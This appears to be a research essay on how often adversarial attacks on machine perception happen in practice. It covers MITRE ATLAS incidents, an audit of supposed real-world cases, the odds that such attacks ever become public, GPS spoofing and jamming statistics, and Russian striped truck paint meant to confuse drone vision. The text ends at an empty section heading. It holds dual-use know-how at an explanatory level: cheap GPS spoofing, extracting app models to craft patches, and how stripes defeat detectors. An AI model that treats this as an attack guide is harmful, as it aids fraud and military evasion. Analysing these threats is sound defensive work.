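Most newer incidents in ATLAS don't involve cameras. Seven of the 18 date from 2025 or 2026, and they involve such things as malicious software packages, malicious model files and the mass copying of a chatbot's answers. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a talk on real attacks, likewise took its examples of recent malicious activity from generative AI and the systems that host AI. Companies evidently report the attacks on AI that they find, so the lack of computed patterns is somewhat more telling than it would be if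 the catalogue had stopped growing.

### How labels inflate the record

The *Case Studies Page*, an early list of cases for the catalogue's predecessor, introduced its 11 entries with the claim that attacks "are being seen in-the-wild". MITRE now classes seven of them as exercises. The other four are the Shanghai theft, the Clearview exposure, a large number of altered malware samples on a file-sharing service, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. That claim was true of some attacks on machine learning, but of these four cases, only the Shanghai theft involved deceiving a vision model.

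A rating in MITRE's present catalogue could mislead readers in the same way. MITRE rates "Adversarial AI Attack Implementations" as "Realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. The description names CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and FoolBox, which are research libraries for computing adversarial examples. But the tools in two of the incidents tagged with this technique were a program that animates photographs and one that rewrites malware. MITRE's description does cover tools that were not designed to attack AI, but someone who reads only the name and the rating could easily conclude that criminals have been caught using libraries such as CleverHans.

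The ratings can also understate real-world use. MITRE rates "Physical Countermeasures", which include printed patterns and disguises, as "Demonstrated", although the ID.me fraudster wore wigs. Because the ratings depend on how someone tagged each step of each case, they can't replace reading the cases.

Academic surveys use "incident" even more loosely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists six "Notable Attack Incidents", involving credit-card fraud detection, a chatbot, a stop sign, a spam filter, traffic signs and voice assistants. Researchers demonstrated all six, and Wang and colleagues note that the stop-sign attack had not caused any real accident. Elsewhere they describe "one recent incident" in which a laser made a self-driving car's camera miss a trolleybus and road signs, but they cite a study that they also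 use as an example of research on attacks. None of these seven cases involved a malicious attacker, so none belongs in a list of real-world attacks.

### An audit of "real-world" cases

Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris checked such claims in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, posted in 2023 and published at a conference on AI and ethics in 2025. They counted an attack as real only if it hit an organization that did not want it and the attacker intended harm. They started with MITRE's case studies and dropped any that lacked a detailed outside account or relied on human effort alone. They then added well-known papers and other examples described as practical or real, for a total of eight cases.

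They then looked for six problems in each case:

1. The attacker would have to pass up an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not give a real attacker what they wanted.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with methods outside machine learning.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting with selected data.
5. Academics carried it out without malice, sometimes against a real product.
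6. Outsiders found the weakness and disclosed it to the victim, which then fixed it.

| Case | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers added harmless text to malware so that it passed | 6 |
| Translation services | Researchers copied a model by querying it | 2, 4, 5 |
| Face-recognition leak | The Clearview exposure | 6 |
| "Adversarial" hat | Researchers put a printed computed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | 1, 2, 4 |
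| ProofPoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to get past the real one | 2, 6 |
| Shanghai tax office | Thieves injected false video | 3 |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | None |
| Speaker recognition | Researchers played a computed sound while speaking to pass as someone else | 2, 3, 4 |

Problems 1 to 3 on the list are reasons to worry less about an attack, whether or not it happened, while problems 4 to 6 are reasons to doubt that anyone carried it out with malice. Six of the eight cases, all but the Shanghai theft and the search dispute, have at least one problem from 4 to 6. Raff and colleagues note that the search dispute required no machine learning. Therefore, none of the eight is a malicious attack with an optimized input.

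The hat is the only case that used a pattern computed to fool a camera. It was much less effective against face-recognition models other than the one it was designed to attack, and a strange printed sticker on someone's forehead would probably attract a guard's attention.

Eight cases is a small sample, and selecting them took some judgement. MITRE has added the ID.me, phishing and ProKYC entries since the audit first appeared, but none of them would change the result.

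Raff and colleagues use the audit to argue that most companies should not pay for robust models, which are trained to resist adversarial inputs, because these are usually more expensive and less accurate. Their simplest calculation assumes that a robust model stops every attack, an ordinary one stops none, and all errors are equally harmful. Robustness is then worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than the share of inputs that are attacks, multiplied by the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, that limit is 0.95 percentage points. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, the limit is about 0.001 points.

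This explains why the frequency of attacks matters so much to defenders, though assuming equal costs is unrealistic for a bank or an army. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, financial institutions and companies that supply models to others. They also expect computed attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security.

### Who would notice?

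Two of the three malicious perception attacks in ATLAS show how such cases are discovered. In California, the benefits agency and ID.me found the fraud and reported it to federal authorities, but only after one man had filed at least 180 false claims. Researchers found the phishing pages because a company had kept its records and gave them access. Security researchers found the ProKYC tool on sale to criminals. Investigators could work from losses in the first case, stored images in the second and a criminal market in the third.

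A computed pattern that makes a camera miss something may go unnoticed. When an attacker impersonates a bank customer, the customer eventually notices missing money, and the bank can look up the selfie that opened the account. When an attacker makes a detector miss a person or a van, the software raises no alert, so nobody has a reason to look. Even if the operator stores the video, it probably reviews only the alerts. By contrast, if a number-plate camera reads the wrong number, an innocent driver may receive a fine and complain.

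An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a private copy of the model leaves no trace of that work with the operator. According to MITRE, an attacker can test a pattern once and then use it against many devices that run the same model. The Google Photos exercise shows how an attacker might get a copy. Researchers found some of the app's models stored unencrypted, and they captured the encrypted ones after the app had decrypted them to run.

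Someone who did review the image might mistake a patch for a fashionable print, and the phishing study showed that even specialists can't always tell whether an input was optimized. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's predictions against careful human labels, which gives an upper limit on how common attacks are. If an operator checks 3,000 randomly chosen images and finds no attack, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of inputs, provided that the reviewers would recognize one. Random checks can therefore rule out common attacks but are very unlikely to find a rare one, and for a camera network that reads a million plates a day, 0.1% is still 1,000 attacks a day.

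Several things make an attack harder to keep secret. Police who arrest someone with a printed pattern may find the file it came from. Attackers who can't inspect the target will often fail. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Each failure leaves the operator with a correctly detected object that has an odd pattern on it. A method that many criminals use also needs sellers, who have to advertise.

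### Who would have to tell?

Victims who understand what happened may still say nothing. A bank has little to gain from announcing that a printed pattern defeats its face check, and an army that admitted a pattern had fooled its drones would be telling others that the pattern works. The attacking army would also want to keep the method secret so it could keep using it. According to its fact sheet, MITRE offers companies protected or anonymous reporting. This may encourage reports, but specialists can then know about a case that never becomes public.

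The main reporting laws that might apply in 2026 depend on the harm done, so they would cover only some of these attacks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organization 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. That would normally include an adversarial face image used to get into someone else's bank account, but not a pattern that hid a smuggler's van from a camera, because no personal data leaked. The US road-safety regulator's order on automated driving, first issued in 2021, covers certain crashes, so it would not require a report if a car misread an altered sign and stopped safely.

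The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but its rules for those systems do not apply yet, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. None of these three laws specifically requires anyone to find out whether an input was optimized. A regulator could receive a report of such an attack and record it as ordinary fraud or a software fault.

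### How much silence can hide

An attack becomes a confirmed public case only if someone keeps the evidence, examines it, recognizes the attack and publishes the findings. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 10%, 20% and 10%, each given that the previous steps happened, an attack would have a 0.1% chance of becoming public. These figures are invented to illustrate how a few ordinary obstacles can keep nearly all attacks from becoming public.

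If *N* attacks occurred, and each independently had a chance *p* of becoming a confirmed public case, then the chance that none did is

$$(1-p)^N$$

because every one of the *N* attacks has to stay hidden.

| Chance that each attack becomes public | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 300 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 3,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
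| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

If *p* is 1%, having no public cases would be unsurprising after 100 attacks but surprising after 300. If *p* is 0.1%, it would be unsurprising even after 1,000. When *p* is small, the chance of having no public cases depends almost entirely on *N* × *p*, the expected number of such cases. Having none is hard to explain once that number exceeds about three. The absence of public cases therefore puts an upper limit on the likely number of attacks only if we have a reasonable estimate of *p*.

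To work out from these percentages how likely it is that the attacks happened, we also need to know how plausible the attacks were to begin with. Suppose an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that there have been no attacks or 300. If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming public and none has, the analyst's probability that there were 300 should fall from 50% to about 5%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it should fall only to about 43%.

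The formula also assumes that attacks are exposed independently of one another, which is doubtful for armed forces. If ten secret programmes each use a pattern 100 times, there have been 1,000 attacks but only ten secrets to keep. If each programme has a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that all ten stay hidden is 35%. If 1,000 independent attacks each had a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 0.004%.

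Comparing optimized attacks with crude ones avoids having to guess *p*. If half of all malicious attacks on perception were optimized, and investigators were equally likely to expose either kind, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three in ATLAS were crude, so three cases are weak evidence. The 100 suspicious phishing pages are better evidence. If 3% of such pages were optimized, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 5%. But this assumes that the reviewers would have recognized an optimized page.

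The lack of confirmed public cases is therefore strongest as evidence against routine criminal use of computed patterns where victims lose money and companies keep the images. If even one in 100 of those attacks led to a confirmed public case, several hundred attacks would probably have produced at least one. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against use by a smuggler who slips past a camera a few times, or an army that tries a pattern on a handful of vehicles and keeps the results secret. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders could detect these attacks themselves, as they can with GPS jamming, which affects every receiver within range.

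## GPS spoofing and drone jamming as a standard of comparison

Interference with satellite navigation is the best-documented hostile attack on machine sensing. Aircraft, ships and drones find their position with satellite systems such as the American GPS, the Russian GLONASS and the European Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. With four satellites, it can calculate its position and correct its own clock. An error of a millionth of a second in one travel time makes the calculated distance wrong by 300 metres.

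### Why the signals are easy to drown or imitate

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are extremely weak when they arrive. Strength falls with the square of distance, which gives a nearby transmitter a large advantage:

$$\frac{\text{attacker's signal}}{\text{satellite's signal}} = \frac{P_a / d_a^2}{P_s / d_s^2}$$

Here *P* is the power each transmitter sends towards the receiver and *d* is its distance from the receiver. A GPS satellite focuses its signal on the Earth, so the signal is about as strong as one from a 500-watt transmitter that radiates equally in all directions. If an attacker's one-watt transmitter is 10 km from an aircraft, with nothing in between, its signal arrives about 8,000 times stronger than the satellite's.

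A jamming signal must be far stronger than the GPS signal, because a receiver can use the GPS signal's known code to pick it out of noise hundreds of times stronger. Spoofing takes much less power, since the false signal carries the right code and only has to be somewhat stronger than the real one.

Most civilian receivers can't verify who sent a signal. The US military encrypts its own GPS signals, but the civilian signal has a public format and has long carried no digital signature. Galileo began offering signed navigation data as a regular service in 2025. The signatures help only receivers built to check them, and they don't protect against jamming.

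GPS spoofing equipment once cost tens of thousands of dollars and took an expert to run. By 2019, all the parts together cost less than $350 and the software was free, according to *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a report by C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies conflict and security.

GPS spoofing can be blatant or covert. In 2013 researchers at the University of Texas used a $2,000 device to feed a slowly drifting false position to an $80 million yacht without setting off an alarm. The captain made small corrections for the apparent drift, which took the yacht off course. Most of the spoofing that C4ADS investigated was blatant, giving receivers positions so wrong that any sailor would notice.

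### Ships that appeared at airports

In June 2017, the captain of the merchant ship *Atria*, off the Russian port of Gelendzhik, noticed that the navigation display showed the ship at Gelendzhik airport, about 20 km away. More than two dozen other ships reported similar problems that day.

Large ships continually broadcast their position over a radio system called AIS. The position normally comes from satellite navigation, so a spoofed ship broadcasts a false one. C4ADS searched AIS records from January 2013 to November 2018 for ships that were clearly at sea but reported being at a civilian airport, then compared their tracks with those of other ships to rule out broken equipment. It found 9,883 instances affecting 1,311 ships, the earliest in February 2016. Earlier public reports had put the number of ships at about 450 or fewer.

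The use of airports as false positions suggests that the spoofing was meant to keep drones away. Many commercial drones have software that makes them land or turn back near an airport, so a false airport position protects the area around the transmitter. In remote places such as Arkhangelsk and Vladivostok, the spoofing coincided with visits by President Putin. In September 2017 it appeared at a shipyard near Vladivostok within minutes of his speech there.

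C4ADS looked for ships whose reported positions were at airports, so it would have missed spoofing that placed ships anywhere else. It would also have missed spoofing in waters with few ships. The count is therefore a minimum. 94% of the instances were around Gelendzhik, Sochi and Saint Petersburg, which may partly reflect how busy those waters are.

C4ADS studied Syria using a GPS receiver on the International Space Station. Researchers at the University of Texas analysed three recordings from spring 2018. As the station passes over a transmitter, the frequency it receives falls, just as a siren's pitch drops when an ambulance goes by. The timing and shape of that fall depend on the transmitter's location. The researchers used this pattern to trace the signals to the north-western part of Khmeimim airbase, which Russian forces were using. An aircraft flying near the transmitter would have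 received false signals 500 times stronger than the real ones.

### How many flights and ships

GPS interference has grown from a local oddity into a routine hazard for airlines since the full-scale war in Ukraine began in 2022. IATA, the main airline trade association, tracks GPS losses in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), using data that aircraft record automatically. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, and was almost unchanged in 2025, at a provisional 57.1. Some of these losses have innocent causes, such as solar storms.

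Other counts use different methods. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports that six governments around the Baltic counted disrupted flights in their region. The Map Room's *More on Suspected Russian GPS Interference in the Baltic* (2025) quotes the number of reports Sweden's transport agency received. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives one global figure from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, and another from an expert workgroup.

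| Measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPS losses that aircraft recorded (IATA) | August 2021 to December 2025 | About 1.5 million in 30.7 million flights |
| Disrupted flights in the Baltic region (six governments) | January to April 2025 | Nearly 123,000 |
| Interference events (ICAO) | January 2023 to September 2024 | 36,253 |
| Spoofed flights (workgroup estimate) | One month | 41,000 |
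| Reports to the Swedish agency | 2025, up to 28 August | 733 |

The workgroup's estimate for a single month is higher than ICAO's count for 21 months. Under-reporting probably explains much of this kind of gap. ICAO (2026) published pilot reporting ratios of only 2.6% to 8.1% for December 2025 to May 2026. Trends in reports also need careful interpretation. According to IATA (2026), airlines reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, but the rate of automatically recorded losses rose by only 43%. Some of the increase in reported jamming may come from more flights or more diligent crews.

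Even so, interference is clearly widespread. In April 2025 it affected more than 27% of flights in the Baltic region. Its effects can also outlast the attack. According to ICAO's figures, 397 transatlantic flights were spoofed over the Black Sea. About 10% of them were still broadcasting positions of unknown reliability when they reached the Atlantic.

In the Gulf, where war between Iran and the US and Israel broke out in 2026, more than 700 flights had experienced suspected GPS spoofing by March, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. By November, jamming was disrupting navigation on up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). That figure probably includes many ships at anchor, since a bulletin from JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, put traffic through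 the strait at only about 30 ships a day in late September. The same bulletin lists three drone or projectile attacks on ships in four days, one of them fatal, and mentions interference with satellite navigation only as a recurring condition.

### How investigators prove it

A single receiver that loses its position may be faulty, but when many unconnected receivers fail together, a shared outside cause is far more likely. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Californian port of Long Beach radioed in at about the same time (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*). On 9 November, dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby lost GPS (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

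The pattern of failures also helps to locate the transmitter. The Earth's curve blocks a distant transmitter's signal from low aircraft but not from high ones, so each aircraft that loses or keeps GPS narrows down where the transmitter could be. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an aviation data company's own analysis, used this method on the Dutch event. It found that about 80 aircraft lost GPS within 19 minutes and placed the source at sea level, north of the island of Texel. Monitoring systems can miss an event that short. GPSJAM, a public website that maps interference day by day, showed nothing unusual.

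Identifying who is responsible for the interference takes more evidence. The Latvian Civil Aviation Agency reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden pooled their monitoring data and concluded that the sources of the Baltic interference were in Russia. It also reports that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that oversees radio, confirmed this, and that ICAO's council formally demanded in 2025 that Russia stop. The union relied on the six countries' data, so its finding is not fully independent. Russia has denied Estonian and Finnish accusations of jamming, according to The Watch, a US military magazine.

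C4ADS traced signals to a base that Russian forces used but did not formally accuse the Russian government, according to Axios' *How Russia tampers with GPS* (2019).

Intent is even harder to establish. A transmitter that protects a president from drones also misleads passing ships, and Russian-flagged ships were among the most affected in the C4ADS data. In the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys, who leads the Texas research, ties much of the Russian activity to the war in Ukraine but considers interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, more likely to be offensive. If he is right, the Baltic case is malicious, affects deployed systems and is officially confirmed, and lacks only an optimized input.

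### Accidents

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into a mountain in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US agency that investigates air accidents, states that the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew reported losing GPS, as did the crews of three other aircraft. This is evidence that interference occurred, but it does not prove that interference caused the crash.

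The controller asked for the jamming to stop, and it did within minutes. The crew then said they could see their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At about 00:10 air traffic control told the military it could resume jamming. Five minutes later, on a moonless night, the aircraft hit the mountains between it and the airport.

*GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes the crash as apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. That goes further than the preliminary report, which describes the jamming but gives no cause for the crash. The jamming was part of a military exercise, so the case is not malicious. In the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), Humphreys explains that the Army surrounds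 the test range with jammers to drown out its own spoofing tests before they can mislead civilian aircraft. A crew notices jamming at once but can miss false positions.

The best-known shipping case has less official support. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, a day after the British navy's shipping-security office warned of GPS interference there. Analysts compared the ship's broadcast positions with a satellite photograph published by gCaptain, a shipping news site, and judged that some of the positions were false. Several commercial firms blamed spoofing, but the owner had not publicly confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The false positions make spoofing a likely cause, but they don't show what the crew relied on to navigate.

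The crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight in December 2024, which killed 38 people, shows how easily the two questions can be confused. The crew had reported losing GPS near Grozny, according to the encyclopedia article *Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243*. But investigators found that parts of a warhead had presumably damaged the aircraft, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

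### Two ways to stop a drone by radio

A small attack drone usually depends on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. Many drones also use satellite navigation. Anyone trying to stop a drone has to know which of these signals it needs.

Jamming the control link drowns out the pilot's commands. The jamming gets stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone flies away from the pilot and towards a vehicle carrying a jammer. If the two transmitters are equally powerful, and the drone is 100 metres from the jammer and 5 km from the pilot, the jamming arrives 2,500 times stronger than the commands. A drone that loses the link may hover, land, try to fly home or crash, depending on its settings.

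Interfering with a drone's satellite navigation leaves the pilot in control, and a pilot who steers by live video may hardly need GPS. But a long-range drone that flies to stored coordinates may have no control link to jam, so the defender has to jam its satellite signals or replace them with false ones to divert the drone.

Public estimates of how many drones jamming has stopped in Ukraine are poor. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In a 2025 report on the war's third year, they estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian drones flown by live video failed to reach their targets. Both figures include drones lost for other reasons, such as gunfire and technical faults. Jamming is widely agreed to be a major cause, but the reason a particular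 drone was lost is seldom recorded.

### What makes a visual pattern different

| | Interference with satellite navigation | Optimized visual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A transmitter, with parts for a basic spoofer costing under $350 in 2019 | A computer, plus a printer or paint |
| Knowledge of the target | The public signal format, which is the same for all civilian GPS receivers | The model, its outputs or a good surrogate |
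| Victims per attack | Every vulnerable receiver in the transmitter's line of sight | Only the systems whose cameras see the object |
| Observability | Bystanders' receivers record it, and outsiders can locate the transmitter | Often only the camera's operator has the images |
| Reusability | The same device works in many places, and its user can change the false position | The pattern may work on every copy of one model but fail on another model or after an update |

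GPS spoofing and adversarial patches differ mainly in how much an attacker can learn about the target. Someone who wants to spoof GPS can read how the signal works and test the transmitter on any phone, but few people can study a military drone's vision model or test a patch against it. Equipment is a minor difference, since a printed patch can cost less than a spoofer.

Jamming and spoofing put armed forces at risk because an enemy can locate the transmitter and shoot at it. An adversarial pattern emits no signal and affects only the systems that observe it, so an attacker who values secrecy might prefer one if it worked reliably.

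An attack is much more likely to become public if it has many victims. If each crew in the Dutch event had only a 2.6% chance of reporting the problem, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report from 80 aircraft would still be 88%. When a pattern fools one camera, only one operator might report it. Comparing 1.5 million GPS losses with the lack of confirmed pattern attacks therefore exaggerates the difference in how often the two happen.

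Even an accurate count of jamming and spoofing incidents would be little help in judging how well vision models resist attack, because jamming and spoofing corrupt a signal and don't exploit anything a model has learned. The record supports the view that attackers choose a cheap and dependable method when they have one, but a jammer can't get a fraudster past a face check or a van past a number-plate camera. People with those aims have to deceive the camera or find a way around it.

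### From radio links to onboard vision

Jamming has been successful enough that some drone makers now connect the drone to its pilot with a thin glass fibre, which unwinds in flight and cannot be jammed. This has made jamming less useful, but the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

Others use the drone's own camera to guide it. In the simplest version, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and software keeps the drone pointed at it through the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in a 2025 report on autonomous warfare in Ukraine that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If that is roughly right, manufacturers have a strong reason to add camera guidance. Cameras can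 also replace satellite navigation by matching the ground below against stored images.

Not all of this software is vulnerable to the same attack. A tracker that follows a region of the image chosen by the pilot may never classify what is in it, so a pattern designed to make a truck register as something else might not make the tracker lose it. A drone that searches for trucks by itself depends on a trained detector, which adversarial patches are designed to fool. Jamming does little against such a drone once it is on its way, so the vehicle's appearance becomes one of the few things its crew can change. The striped trucks and tyre-covered aircraft of the war in Ukraine may be early attempts at this kind of defence.

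## Camouflage aimed at machine vision in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold striped patterns began to circulate on Telegram and X. The paint is the strongest public candidate for a case of an armed force using a visual pattern against an enemy's vision models. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two designs on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The painters seem to have put white over the usual dark green, possibly with black in places.

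Ukraine was then sending attack drones up to 200 km behind the front to destroy supply vehicles. An open-source project counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May, according to an article on the Belarusian news site Charter 97, *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). Painting the vehicles was a quick and cheap defence to try.

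### Who says the paint targets AI

Russian accounts that specify a drone identify it as the Hornet. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported in June 2026 that Ukraine had used this American-made polystyrene drone since the spring, at a reported cost of $6,000 each. In its "choose-and-forget" mode, an operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then steers itself into it. Paint could therefore stop the software from flagging a truck, or make the drone lose the truck after the operator has selected it. Newdick presumes that the painters were thinking of the search phase, before a target is selected. Paint also has a better chance of working in that phase, because the tracking software may not classify the target at all.

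The evidence about intent is second-hand. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), on the Russian news site www1.ru, links the paint scheme to the Hornet's optics but cites only unspecified "available information". A Russian military blogger made the same link, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. None of these accounts quotes a Russian official or anyone who painted a truck. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the purpose was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting", which is a reasonable inference from the circumstances.

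The closest thing to an official statement comes from a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, who told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. He wouldn't discuss specifics.

### Why stripes might confuse a detector

Most reports compare the trucks with the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. The comparison explains little about how the paint might work against a drone. Dazzle paint used bold shapes to make it harder for submarine crews to estimate a ship's speed and heading, which they needed to aim a torpedo. In *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Khomenko reports the trade publication Defense Express's point that image-recognition software doesn't rely on the same visual measurements.

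Todd Humphreys, whose Radionavigation Laboratory in Texas traced the GPS spoofing in Syria, gives a better explanation. He told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on. His laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes the underlying weakness as "brittleness", meaning that a model often relies on very specific features to recognize an object.

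If nearly all the trucks in the training images were plain green, the model may have learned to recognize trucks by their large, even panels above dark wheels. Stripes put strong edges across the panels and break up the outline of the wheels. If this lowers the score for "truck" below the software's detection threshold, the operator gets no alert.

The score may not fall that far, because models often classify unfamiliar inputs correctly. A pattern that wasn't computed against the model may raise the score as easily as lower it, like the random changes to the four-pixel detector, so the painters would be relying on the size of the change.

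Lowering the software's detection threshold would help Ukraine catch more of the odd-looking military vehicles, but it would also flag more civilian ones, which share the roads where Ukraine targets trucks. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses.

### How much of the pattern the drone can see

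Stripes can only confuse a detector if the camera can resolve them. When a camera looks straight at an object, the number of pixels across that object is roughly

$$n = \frac{N\,w}{2D\tan(\theta/2)}$$

where *N* is the number of pixels across the image, *w* is the object's width, *D* is its distance and θ is the camera's angle of view. The Hornet's camera specifications are not in any of the published accounts of the paint, so the table below assumes an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view.

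| Distance | 30 cm stripe | 7 m truck |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17 pixels | 388 pixels |
| 300 m | 1.7 pixels | 39 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 0.5 pixels | 12 pixels |

At 1,000 metres each pixel covers about 60 cm, or one light and one dark stripe, so the stripes blend into grey and the detector receives an image close to that of a plain grey truck. At 30 metres the stripes are clear, but by then the operator has probably chosen the target. The paint is most likely to help between these distances. A zoom lens or wider stripes would extend that range.

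### Heat, human eyes and an easily hunted pattern

Ukrainian drones reportedly use thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on thermal imaging, because stripes don't change a vehicle's appearance in infrared. Her claim may be slightly too strong, since paint can affect how a surface gives off heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute left open whether this paint did so, or whether crews had combined it with thermal camouflage.

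People are a harder problem for the painters. Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorizes a strike, and any human who sees a zebra-striped truck will recognize it as a truck. The effect of the paint depends on how closely people are watching. If the software flags a truck with probability *a*, and the operator spots an unflagged truck with probability *h*, the chance that one of them finds it is

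$$P = a + (1-a)\,h$$

Suppose the software flags 80% of plain trucks and the operator spots 30% of those it misses, so together they find 86%. If painted stripes cut the software's rate to 40% and the operator still spots 30% of the trucks it misses, the total falls to 58%. But stripes are conspicuous. If the operator spots 80% of the striped trucks that the software misses, the total is 88%, and the crew would have been slightly safer without the paint.

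The paint would become more useful as each operator supervises more drones and looks at less unflagged video. In this invented example, if the operator spots only 10% of unflagged trucks of either kind, the total found is 82% of plain trucks and 46% of striped ones. Humphreys's laboratory expects the tactic to become more common for this reason, though it noted in July that remote human operators were still flying battlefield drones.

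Unlike ordinary camouflage, the pattern could also make the trucks easier to identify. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a drone trained to find the stripes could treat every match as hostile.

### What is known about results

Many people have offered opinions on the paint, including Russian Telegram channels. Military Informant thought it unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones, but added that only use in practice would show whether it did. Two Majors wrote that such paint would help only if the KAMAZ were driving in a herd of zebras. According to Charter 97, Two Majors also said that the AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had all recognized both the truck and the attempt at camouflage.

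That test is weak evidence about the Hornet, because those systems are large general-purpose models running in data centres, while the $6,000 drone has to find a truck from the air using software that its own hardware can run. Two Majors asserted that the Hornet's "more primitive" vision would cope too, but apparently had no way to test this.

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who leads a Ukrainian drone regiment, also dismissed the paint, saying on 3 June that it "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the trucks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he would have had good reason to say this even if the paint were causing trouble. His claim could also be true even if the software missed some striped trucks, as long as his operators saw them.

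Strike videos can't settle the matter either, because drone units publish their hits. A video of a burning striped truck shows that the paint failed once. To find out whether the paint lowers the risk, an analyst would have to compare the share of striped and plain trucks hit on the same roads in the same weeks, or run footage of both through the drone's own detector. Nobody seems to have published either comparison by early December 2026. Analysts could probably have collected the data well into the summer, since in August the commander of Ukraine's drone forces was still describing strikes in Crimea as the first phase of a campaign (Arhirova, 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*).

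Another disguise appeared within days of the first photographs. Khomenko's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* describes a monitoring project's report of 8 June that a military Ural truck in northern Crimea had been repainted in civilian colours and modified to resemble a commercial dump truck. The driver wore civilian clothes, but the truck still had military plates. This disguise works in the opposite way to the stripes, by making the truck resemble a familiar class of vehicle that a detector should ignore. It might also fool the operator, which the stripes would not. One truck doesn't show that Russian forces had given up on stripes.

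### How quickly retraining could end the benefit

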